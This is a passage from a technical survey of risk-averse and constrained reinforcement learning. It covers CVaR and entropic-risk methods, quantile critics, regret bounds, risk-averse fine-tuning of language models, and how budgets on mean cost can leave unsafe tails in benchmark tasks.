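Only about $\alpha N$ of the $N$ episodes in a batch affect the update, so the variance of the estimate is roughly $1/\alpha$ times what it would be if every episode counted. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) describes this as a loss of sample efficiency by a factor of $1/\alpha$ compared with ordinary policy gradients. At $\alpha = 0.01$, a learner would need about a hundred times as many episodes.

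The discarded episodes can also be the most useful for learning. Early in training, a few episodes may succeed because the policy happened to choose good actions. *Return Capping* (2025) points out that these successes lie outside the worst fraction $\alpha$, so they do not affect training.

Sometimes the gradient is zero. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this in a small maze, where the standard CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 10, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The shortest path crosses a square whose reward has a standard deviation of 30, while a slightly longer path avoids it. An untrained policy mostly wanders until it reaches the step limit, so the worst tenth of episodes all return −100. The VaR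 is then also −100, every difference $G - \hat q$ is zero, and the policy never changes.

### Making more use of each episode

Greenberg and colleagues start training with $\alpha$ near 1, when nearly every episode contributes to the update, and gradually lower it to the target so that the policy can learn from its early successes. But *Return Capping* warns that if the policy with the best average return is very different from the best risk-averse policy, training can get stuck at the former.

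Greenberg and colleagues also make bad episodes more common in training. With a simulator, an operator could raise the accident rate on the new road from 5% to 50% and give each accident a tenth of its usual weight, so the estimate stays correct on average. They prove that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the gradient's variance by a factor of $1/\alpha$ and recover the efficiency of ordinary policy gradients. Nobody knows the tail in advance, so their method searches for simulator settings that produce it. Luo and colleagues object that this requires control over the environment, which is unavailable in many applications. In 2022, Prashanth and Fu knew of no reinforcement learning algorithm for CVaR that combined this kind of variance reduction with a proof of convergence.

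Capping returns uses every episode and leaves the environment unchanged. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) shows that if $q^*$ is the VaR of the best policy, minimizing the expected shortfall below $q^*$ is the same as maximizing the expected value of $\min(G, q^*)$. On the two roads at $\alpha = 0.1$, the best policy always takes the old road and its VaR is 0. With returns capped at 0, the old road averages 0 and the new road −2, so a risk-neutral learner would choose correctly. But $q^*$ is unknown until the problem is solved, and with a cap above about 10.5, the same learner would choose the new road.

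Luo and colleagues instead build on the observation that an agent often needs to be cautious in only a few states. For example, a driver on an empty highway can drive normally. In each state $s$, their agent follows an adjustable policy $\pi'$ with probability $w(s)$ and a risk-neutral policy $\pi^n$ otherwise. They train $\pi'$ and $w(s)$ with the CVaR gradient, and $\pi^n$ on all the episodes collected so far. The risk-neutral policy reaches the goal early in training, so the worst episodes no longer all have the same return.

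In the maze, the mixture learned to take the longer path, and $w$ was high only near the start, where the two paths divide. In a moon-landing task, landing on the right added noise with a standard deviation of 100. The mixture landed on the left more often than a risk-neutral learner and earned about as much. With two simulated robots, a half-cheetah and a four-legged "ant", the plain CVaR gradient left the robot near its starting point, while the mixture learned to move away from the noisy region. In these tests, each CVaR update used only three to six tail episodes.

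The comparison somewhat favors the mixture. In the maze, Luo and colleagues gave it a ready-made optimal risk-neutral policy. The tasks also suit it, because the danger is confined to one region and avoiding that region lowers the average return little or not at all. They acknowledge that they did not study problems that require caution almost everywhere.

### Critics that predict quantiles

Policy gradients computed on whole episodes penalize every action in a bad episode equally. A *critic*, a second network that predicts the return following each action, can give more specific feedback. An ordinary critic predicts the mean return, whereas *distributional reinforcement learning* predicts the whole distribution, usually as a set of quantiles $Z(s,a;u)$, where $u$ between 0 and 1 is the quantile level.

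To train such a critic, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021), in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, draw a random level $u'$ for each transition, form the target $r + \gamma Z(s',a';u')$, and compare it with the current prediction at another level $u$. The error is weighted by $u$ if the target exceeds the prediction and by $1-u$ otherwise. At $u = 0.1$, overestimates are weighted nine times as heavily as underestimates, so the average loss is lowest when one target in ten falls below the prediction, which makes the prediction the 0.1 quantile. They also smooth the loss near zero error to keep training stable.

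Reading CVaR from the critic is then simple, since it is the average of the quantiles up to level $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha Z(s,a;u)\, du$$

On the new road, the quantiles are −40 for levels up to 0.05 and 12 for higher levels. Each value covers half the range from 0 to 0.1, so the average over that range is −14, as before.

Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach a goal quickly. Each step carried a penalty of 10, and each step above the speed limit had a 20% chance of a further penalty of 25. The quantile method learned to stay below the limit and had a CVaR of 48.0 at $\alpha = 0.1$. A risk-neutral learner drove as fast as possible, with a mean of 79.8 but a CVaR of 15.6. An earlier risk-averse method that models returns as normally distributed also learned to drive as fast as possible, with a CVaR of 15.8.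 Armengol Urpí and colleagues attribute this to the normal assumption, which led the method to underestimate the variance. But a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance would put the fast policy's CVaR below 20, so the shape of the distribution alone cannot explain the mistake.

### Why greedy choices can miss static CVaR

According to Luo and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that choosing, in every state, the action whose predicted quantiles give the highest CVaR can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

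In the earlier coin example, the greedy rule fails to maximize static CVaR even when the critic's quantiles are exact. The rule selects the gamble in state G because the gamble has the higher CVaR from that state, but the sure reward gives the higher static CVaR before the toss.

The greedy rule does not compute nested CVaR either, because the critic passes whole distributions back from step to step rather than CVaRs. On the trip with three safeguards, the rule would give the correct static value of 11.48 before departure, whereas nested CVaR is −40. If the agent could stay at home for a return of 0, it would make the trip under the greedy rule but stay at home under nested CVaR.

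Lim and Malik's remedy is to track the reward still needed to reach a threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott do for known models, and to choose the action with the smallest expected shortfall. If their update has a unique fixed point, that point is the optimal CVaR policy, but Luo and colleagues note that the update's behavior away from the optimum is poorly understood. In Luo and colleagues' moon-landing test, neither the greedy rule nor this remedy learned a reasonable policy in two million steps.

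### An actor-critic for entropic risk

Entropic risk has a simpler recursion, but its exponentials are hard for a neural network to learn. At $\beta = 0.1$, a return of −1,000 contributes $e^{100}$, which is too large for the single-precision numbers commonly used in neural networks, while a return of 1,000 contributes almost zero.

*Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026, presented at the AI conference AAAI) demonstrates both failures on a standard pole-balancing task. Its sign convention is the opposite of the one used here, so negative $\beta$ means risk-averse. When a critic predicted the exponential directly, the risk-averse settings produced values and gradients close to zero, and the risk-seeking settings produced exploding values. The agent learned the task in only one of four settings.

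To fix this, they have the network predict the logarithm of the exponential value. They cannot average logarithms of sampled targets, because the average of a logarithm differs from the logarithm of an average. They therefore keep the squared error between exponentials, whose gradient contains a factor of the form $e^x(e^x - e^y)$. Factoring out the larger exponential leaves a term between −1 and 1, and they rescale the remaining exponential across the batch and clip it. With these changes, the agent learned the task in all four settings.

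On three simulated robots with noisy regions, this method outperformed an earlier entropic actor-critic on every task. It matched a strong method based on the variance of rewards on two robots and beat it on the third, the ant. Granados and Pacheco caution that the exponential may still be unstable in some settings and that $\beta$ needs tuning for each task. They also add a discount factor for stability, which changes the objective. Their critic uses the same $\beta$ at every step, so with discounting it estimates nested entropic risk. Static entropic risk would require multiplying $\beta$ by the discount factor at each step.

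### What a small alpha costs

All these algorithms could in principle be inefficient for reasons unrelated to risk. Regret bounds show how much of the cost is unavoidable. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, define regret as the sum, over $K$ episodes, of the gap between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used. For returns between 0 and 1, they prove that every algorithm has some problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions on which its expected regret is at least of order

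$$\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\alpha}}$$

The proof compares two actions whose reward is 1 on success and 0 on failure. The first fails with probability $\alpha$, so the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its outcomes are all failures and its CVaR is 0. The second fails with probability $\alpha - \varepsilon$, so its CVaR is $\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the failure rates are 5% and 4%, and the CVaRs are 0 and 0.2. Telling these failure rates apart takes on the order of $\alpha/\varepsilon^2$ trials, or 500 here, while detecting a gap of 0.2 between ordinary means takes on the order of 25.

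Wang and colleagues also give an algorithm that tracks the remaining threshold and adds a bonus to rarely tried actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its regret grows as $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$ in general. The regret matches the lower bound if returns have a continuous distribution whose density stays above some minimum, which excludes the two-road problem. When $\alpha$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the lower bound implies ten times as many episodes for the same average shortfall, and the general upper bound implies a hundred times as many.

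Low CVaR regret does not guarantee safe exploration in a live system, contrary to what Wang and colleagues say, because a bound on the total shortfall still allows many accidents in the early episodes. The exploration bonus also makes the algorithm more likely to try unfamiliar actions.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

A learner that works only from logs causes no accidents while training, but its critic may badly overestimate an action that rarely appears in the data. The policy then favors that action, and the critic uses its own inflated estimate as a target for earlier states. Armengol Urpí and colleagues therefore combine the quantile critic, which handles chance variation, with a restriction on unfamiliar actions. They call the method O-RAAC. One network learns to imitate the logged policy and proposes an action $b$. A second network adjusts it:

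$$\text{action} = b + \lambda\, \xi_\theta(s, b)$$

Training chooses the adjustment $\xi_\theta$ to raise the predicted CVaR, and $\lambda$ limits its size.

They tested the method on logs from three simulated robots and added occasional penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. The table gives the CVaR at 0.1, with the mean in parentheses, for logs of medium quality. O-D4PG and BEAR are risk-neutral methods for learning from logs.

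| Policy | Half-cheetah | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged policy | 9 (344) | −56 (727) | 674 (1,068) |
| O-D4PG | 66 (341) | 31 (308) | 1,008 (1,098) |
| BEAR | 15 (312) | 517 (1,318) | 1,252 (1,575) |
| O-RAAC without imitation | −55 (−52) | 55 (92) | 71 (113) |
| O-RAAC | 214 (331) | 751 (1,282) | 1,416 (1,482) |

Without imitation, O-RAAC did worse than the logged policy on two of the three robots, so aversion to the risk from random outcomes helps little when the critic's estimates are unreliable. With imitation, O-RAAC had the highest CVaR on all three, and its mean stayed close to the best. On the half-cheetah, a version trained for $\alpha = 0.25$ had an even higher CVaR at 0.1, 252 against 214. This difference could be due to chance or to a smaller $\alpha$ making the training signal noisier.

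The method has weak theoretical support for its objective. Armengol Urpí and colleagues aim to optimize the risk of the total return, but they justify using a policy based only on the current state with Ruszczyński's theorem about nested risk. Their logs also contained many examples of penalties, which occurred on one in ten risky steps, whereas a fleet's log may contain no serious accidents. And if every logged vehicle took the old road, the imitation network would propose only that road.

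### Fine-tuning language models

The same methods apply to a language model, which writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one response to a prompt. A *reward model*, a separate network usually trained on human judgments, scores the finished response. Developers commonly use these scores in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which adjusts the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

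In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) train on the worst-scored responses instead. They start from a model already trained on acceptable text, use every response in the first iterations, and then gradually reduce the share they keep until only the lowest-scored fraction $\alpha$ remains. As in the work of Greenberg and colleagues, this gradual schedule is meant to let the model learn from successes first.

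They tested it mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One task was to finish a film review positively, and two others were to continue online text without toxicity. The table gives average scores on the worst-scored prompts; higher scores are better.

| Model | Film reviews | Jigsaw comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
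| Risk-averse RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

Risk-averse training improved all three scores. The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between the three training runs. The film-review gain is less certain, because the standard deviations between runs were 0.37 and 0.51. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of acceptable text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. A smaller $\alpha$ generally raised the scores but also perplexity.

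These figures are averages over difficult prompts, not CVaR over all responses. They would exclude an easy prompt that occasionally produces an abusive response.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate CVaR separately for each prompt and then average over prompts. This method detects rare bad responses to easy prompts, but it can understate the risk from a prompt that always fails. Suppose responses to one prompt in ten always score −10 and responses to the rest always score 0. CVaR at 0.1 over all responses is −10, but the average of the separate CVaRs is −1.

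Their main aim was a single model whose caution an operator can adjust after training. The model receives $\alpha$ as an input, and a small network uses it to blend five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the 70 million parameters of their main test model. Another network predicts the threshold in the CVaR formula for each prompt and $\alpha$ level, so every sampled response contributes to training. They trained the model at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at the levels in between. For the safety task, they scored responses with a learned measure of harmfulness, reversing the sign so that higher scores are safer.

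| Model | Safety CVaR at 0.2 | Safety CVaR at 0.8 | Review CVaR at 0.2 | Review CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained for the tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performs nearly as well as separate models trained for each level. On the film reviews, adjusting $\alpha$ is useful because the most cautious model does worse on the broader average. On the safety task, the model trained for $\alpha = 0.1$ beats the one trained for 0.9 even at a test level of 0.8, so an operator could use the cautious model throughout. Liu and colleagues did not solve how to choose $\alpha$. They recommend restricting users in high-stakes settings to a tested range and logging their choices, since changing $\alpha$ can also make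 a model less cautious.

### Reward scores and harm

A better lower tail of the reward distribution means that the model produces fewer responses that the reward model scores badly, or that their scores are less bad. Whether this reduces harm depends on how well the reward model measures harm. In one example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the prompt is the start of a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then turns to the acting. The risk-averse model continues the review by calling the acting fantastic and, later, the story great. This continuation scores well for sentiment but contradicts the review's earlier criticism of the plot.

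CVaR makes some scoring errors more damaging. If the reward model gives a harmless response a very low score, training can weight that response by up to $1/\alpha$. A harmful response with a high score never enters the tail, so the CVaR gradient does not discourage it. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) analyzes a related problem, in which an adversary reverses up to $C$ of the human comparisons used to learn the reward. The part of its regret bound due to ordinary noise grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, while the part due to reversed comparisons grows as $C/\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first part by about 3 and the second by 10.

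The levels in these experiments are also large for a safety claim. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the tail is the worst tenth of responses, so a disastrous response that occurs once in ten thousand would make up a thousandth of the tail. A test of a few thousand prompts could easily miss such a response.

Liu and colleagues checked their results using a different language model as the judge. On the safety task at $\alpha = 0.2$, the judge preferred the separately trained model to the adjustable one in 56.4% of comparisons, a clearer difference than in their CVaR scores (8.58 and 8.54). The original model won no comparisons on this task. This is good evidence that the large gains were not specific to one scorer, although two automated scorers may miss the same problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that people could instead score several responses to each prompt and average the worst of those scores. This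 would catch harmful text that the reward model rates highly, which people would miss if they reviewed only the responses it scored lowest.

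## Cost limits and the bad episodes they leave

Risk measures put safety and performance into one number. Engineers often prefer to keep the two apart with a *constrained MDP*, which is an MDP with a separate safety cost that must stay within a budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the problem as

$$\max_\pi E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

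where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $d$ is the budget. There can be several costs, each with its own budget. Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on the probability of an error is a special case. Lower costs are better, so the bad tail is the upper one, and CVaR at 0.1 is the average cost of the most expensive tenth of episodes.

Suppose in the two-road example that an accident has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.01, and the returns stay the same. The expected cost is 0 on the old road and 0.05 on the new one. The best policy takes the new road on one trip in five, chosen at random. Its expected cost is exactly 0.01, and its expected return is 8.28, compared with 8 for the baseline. This kind of randomness is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. The policy meets the budget on average, but every vehicle that takes the new road still has a 5% chance of an accident.

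### The Lagrangian method

If the model is known and has finitely many states and actions, linear programming finds the best policy. For larger problems, a common approach is the *Lagrangian method*, which charges the policy a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, for each unit of cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; E_\pi[G] - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The learner alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and then it measures the cost and updates the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

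$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy is below it. The new road is worth $9.4 - 0.05\lambda$ and the old road 8, so the preferred road changes at $\lambda = 28$. With $\eta = 100$, the multiplier rises by 4 at each update while the policy takes the new road and falls by 1 while it takes the old one. It climbs to about 28 and stays near there while the policy switches between the roads, taking the new one in about one round in five. The average over all rounds meets the budget, but the final policy either exceeds the budget or leaves it unused.

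Some methods dampen such swings with a controller from engineering. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, give one version. If $e_k$ is the cost above budget in round $k$ and $I_k$ is the running total of these errors, the update is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_k + K_P e_k + K_I I_k + K_D (e_k - e_{k-1})\big)$$

The three constants set how strongly the multiplier reacts to the present error, to past errors and to the latest change. Clipping keeps the multiplier between 0 and a maximum. While the multiplier is at either end, the controller stops adding errors to its running total if they would push the multiplier further out, because a large total would delay the multiplier's return.

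### Constrained policy optimization

A Lagrangian learner may exceed the budget for much of its training. Achiam and colleagues designed *constrained policy optimization* (CPO) to keep every intermediate policy close to the budget. The learner cannot measure the cost of a policy it has not yet run, so CPO estimates it from the current policy's episodes, assuming that the new policy would visit the same states. The estimate is accurate for small changes, so CPO limits each update to policies whose average KL divergence from the current one is at most $\delta$. Among those with an estimated cost within the budget, it selects the one with the highest estimated reward.

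Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after such an update satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. The proof assumes that the learner solves the update exactly and makes no estimation errors. Even then the bound is loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the budget by 140. A stricter version of the update would guarantee that the policy stays within the budget, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

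### What a mean budget permits

All these methods limit the expected cost. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100. The multiplier does not correct this because it depends only on the mean, so its updates would be the same for a policy with a cost of exactly 10 in every episode.

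A budget on mean cost limits the tail only weakly. If costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can account for at most the entire cost, so their average is at most ten times the mean. A mean budget of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth to average up to 250. To guarantee that the worst tenth averages no more than 25, an operator would have to set the mean budget at 2.5.

A policy can also exceed its budget often, but by a small amount each time. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent can move or stay at each of two steps, and each move earns a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. With a budget of 1.95, a policy that moves with probability 0.9 has a mean cost of 1.8, yet it exceeds the budget by 0.05 in 81% of episodes.

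### The tail in standard benchmarks

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the size of these tails in Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot must reach a goal (PointGoal) or press the correct button (PointButton) without touching hazards, and each step in violation has a cost. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a total cost limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, with a new layout each time, and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They called a policy *tail-safe* if this average was at most 25.

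They tested five standard algorithms: Lagrangian versions of the general-purpose learners SAC, PPO and TRPO, along with CPO and FOCOPS, which also limit expected cost.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
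| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of the nine results was tail-safe, and only CPO's was safe on average. The other eight mainly show that the algorithms failed to keep the mean cost within budget, which was their objective. A later test on PointPush1, where the robot has to push an object, shows more clearly how a mean can hide a bad tail. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost was 8 overall and 76 in the worst tenth of episodes, so that tenth accounted for nearly all its cost.

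Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- *Feasibility gating* trains a network to predict whether a violation lies ahead. The policy pursues reward only where the network predicts that it can avoid one, and otherwise minimizes the predicted violation.
- *Budget as state* tells the policy what fraction of its budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is spent.
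- A *tail-driven Lagrangian* updates the multiplier from the worst of the ten latest training episodes, or from their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- A *quantile critic* for costs predicts the tail of the future cost for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty for it.

As the constraints became stricter, all four became useless at the task and remained unsafe. The return fell toward zero, while the worst-tenth cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the worst-tenth cost was between 200 and 420 with the tail-driven Lagrangian and the quantile critic. A robot that stood still in PointGoal1 would presumably have had little or no cost, because the hazards there do not move.

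The results were much better for simulated walking robots, where each step above a speed limit costs 1. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, which combines a quantile critic for costs with exploration that favors actions of uncertain value. Each cell in the table gives the return, then the worst-tenth cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868; 0 | 3,255; 597 | 3,146; 581 |
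| Hopper | 877; 1.0 | 1,164; 97 | 517; 18 |
| Ant | 2,656; 0.9 | 2,909; 6.1 | 171; 15 |
| Walker2d | 1,617; 10.7 | 1,273; 6.8 | 551; 54 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. On four navigation tasks, OQ-SAC and the two Lagrangian methods were all not tail-safe, and their worst-tenth costs ranged from 76 to 475.

The success on walking robots did not depend on modeling the tail. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version of OQ-SAC that penalized only the mean cost was also tail-safe in every run, and on Hopper it earned more reward. In a comparison with one run per setting, SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on both tasks when trained with a cost budget of 10 or 5 instead of 25. Part of the explanation is that OQ-SAC's mean cost was below 1 on the three tasks where it always passed, which by itself keeps the average over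 the worst tenth of episodes below 10.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a learner can control the tail of the cost distribution when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode in a further test stayed within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no reward, and on PointButton1 only 7% of episodes were safe.

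This explanation is partly circular, because a policy with a safe tail and a high return must produce mostly safe, rewarding episodes. Tetteh and Fleming present it only as an association. Every task where a method succeeded involved walking and every task where all methods failed involved navigation, so the cause could be any difference between the two types. To separate the possible causes, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. The worst-tenth cost was 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen, but two hazards gave a higher cost than four, and each setting had only one training run. Most of the main results are based on three runs, and each tail estimate is based on ten episodes.

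Navigation may also be less difficult than these results suggest. Tetteh and Fleming trained for at most a million steps. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained for five million on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with 400 steps per episode and a budget of 10. On PointGoal1, their method kept the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes at 10.0 with a high return. On PointButton1, that average was 12.7, slightly over budget. The worst quarter is a milder test than the worst tenth. On PointGoal1, the worst tenth could still have averaged as much as 25.

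### Critics that estimate the tail

The most direct remedy is to replace the mean cost in the Lagrangian with its CVaR. Yang and colleagues' method, WCSAC, trains one network to predict the mean $Q$ of the future cost and another to predict its variance $V$. It then assumes a normal distribution, for which

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V}$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The multiplier rises when this estimate exceeds the budget.

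Yang and colleagues tested the method in a navigation task with fixed hazards and a budget of 15, using 300 episodes from three training runs.

| Method | Mean cost | Worst-tenth cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
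| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Constraining the mean cost with SAC-Lagrangian met the budget but raised the cost of the worst tenth of episodes to two and a half times its level without a constraint. WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.1$ brought the cost of the worst tenth within the budget, but it had the lowest return of any trained policy.

WCSAC has no proof that its final policy meets the limit, and its assumption that costs are normally distributed can understate the tail. In the example with ten episodes at a cost of 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the formula gives an average cost of 62.7 for the worst tenth of episodes, when the actual average is 100. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, a version of WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its worst-tenth cost on Hopper averaged 180. Quantile critics avoid the normal assumption but also lack a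 guarantee.

Caution can also stop a learner from finding the safe solution. McCarthy and colleagues show this in a maze with a cost limit of 5. The long path always costs 4. The short path usually costs 2, but 10% of the time a guard is present and it costs 20. Its mean cost is 3.8, so a learner that limited the mean cost always chose it. WCSAC should have taken the long path but failed to in seven of ten training runs. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated that path's cost and stopped exploring. Their method trains several cost critics and explores using an optimistic cost estimate where the critics disagree. It found the long path in eight of ten runs, but it does not guarantee safety during training, because the actions it tries may turn out to be costly.

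Hou and colleagues use disagreement in the opposite way, penalizing actions for which the critics predict different costs. They state that the penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

### Optimized certainty equivalents at each step

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger theory for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR. The method replaces the cost $c$ of each step with $t + (c - t)^+/\alpha$, where $t$ is a learned threshold. With $t$ and the multipliers fixed, this becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a modified reward, so any standard algorithm can solve it. The method then adjusts $t$ and the multipliers and repeats.

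They prove that for a fixed threshold the Lagrangian problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one if rewards are bounded and some policy meets every constraint by some margin. For the full problem, this must also hold for all thresholds in a region around the best one. They also prove that, if the objective is smooth and the policy is nearly optimal in every round, the method approaches a point where small changes to the threshold bring no improvement. This point need not be the best solution or satisfy the constraint. With noisy gradients, the bound on the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, where $\varepsilon$ is the desired accuracy, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound by 256.

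Like Rojas and Lee's long-run CVaR, the method measures the risk of single steps rather than whole episodes, which is its main limitation for safety. Suppose a step has cost 1 if it is a violation and 0 otherwise, and a fraction $p$ of steps are violations. When $p$ is below $\alpha$, the CVaR of a step's cost is $p/\alpha$, so limiting the CVaR is the same as setting a stricter limit on the mean cost.

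Lee and colleagues' navigation tests used this kind of cost. After 5 to 10 million training steps, the cost was zero in the last ten episodes on all four tasks. Compared with an unconstrained learner, the return was lower on a goal task (13.56 versus 21.89) and a button task (2.58 versus 24.29), but higher on a pushing task. These are good results, but ten episodes without a violation cannot rule out a policy that violates the limit in one of every four or five episodes.

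### A bound on the chance of exceeding the budget

Instead of limiting the average of the tail, an operator can require that the total cost $C$ exceed a limit $\ell$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. To estimate this probability directly, a learner has to count episodes above the limit, and when $\varepsilon$ is small there are few to count. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use Cantelli's inequality instead. For any distribution with mean $\mu$ below $\ell$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

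$$P(C \ge \ell) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}$$

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ and rearranging gives

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1} \le \ell$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, whereas about two would be enough if costs were normally distributed. No tighter bound that uses only the mean and variance holds for all distributions. In the example with ten episodes at 100, where $\mu = 10$ and $\sigma = 30$, the inequality gives an upper bound of 10% on the probability of a cost of 100 or more, which equals the true probability. A policy that satisfies the rearranged condition also has a CVaR at level $\varepsilon$ of at most $\ell$, so the condition limits the average cost of the worst $\varepsilon$ fraction of episodes as well as how often costs reach the limit.

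Tangri and Calliess built this condition into CPO and called the result Canary. They prove that its estimates stay stable as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, because every episode with some cost contributes to the mean and variance. This advantage disappears if most episodes have zero cost, as on the new road, where only accidents have a cost. They also extend CPO's bound on how far one update can overshoot, assuming bounded costs and no estimation error. The bound becomes infinite without discounting, so it provides no guarantee for their experiments, which did not discount costs.

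Each method was trained 30 times on each of three tasks with $\varepsilon = 0.02$. A run counted as safe if its average chance of exceeding the limit over the second half of training was at most 2%. The first comparison method, CVaR-CPO, limits the CVaR. The second is CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode that exceeds the limit.

| Task | Method | Chance of exceeding the limit | Safe runs | Reward |
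|---|---|---|---|---|
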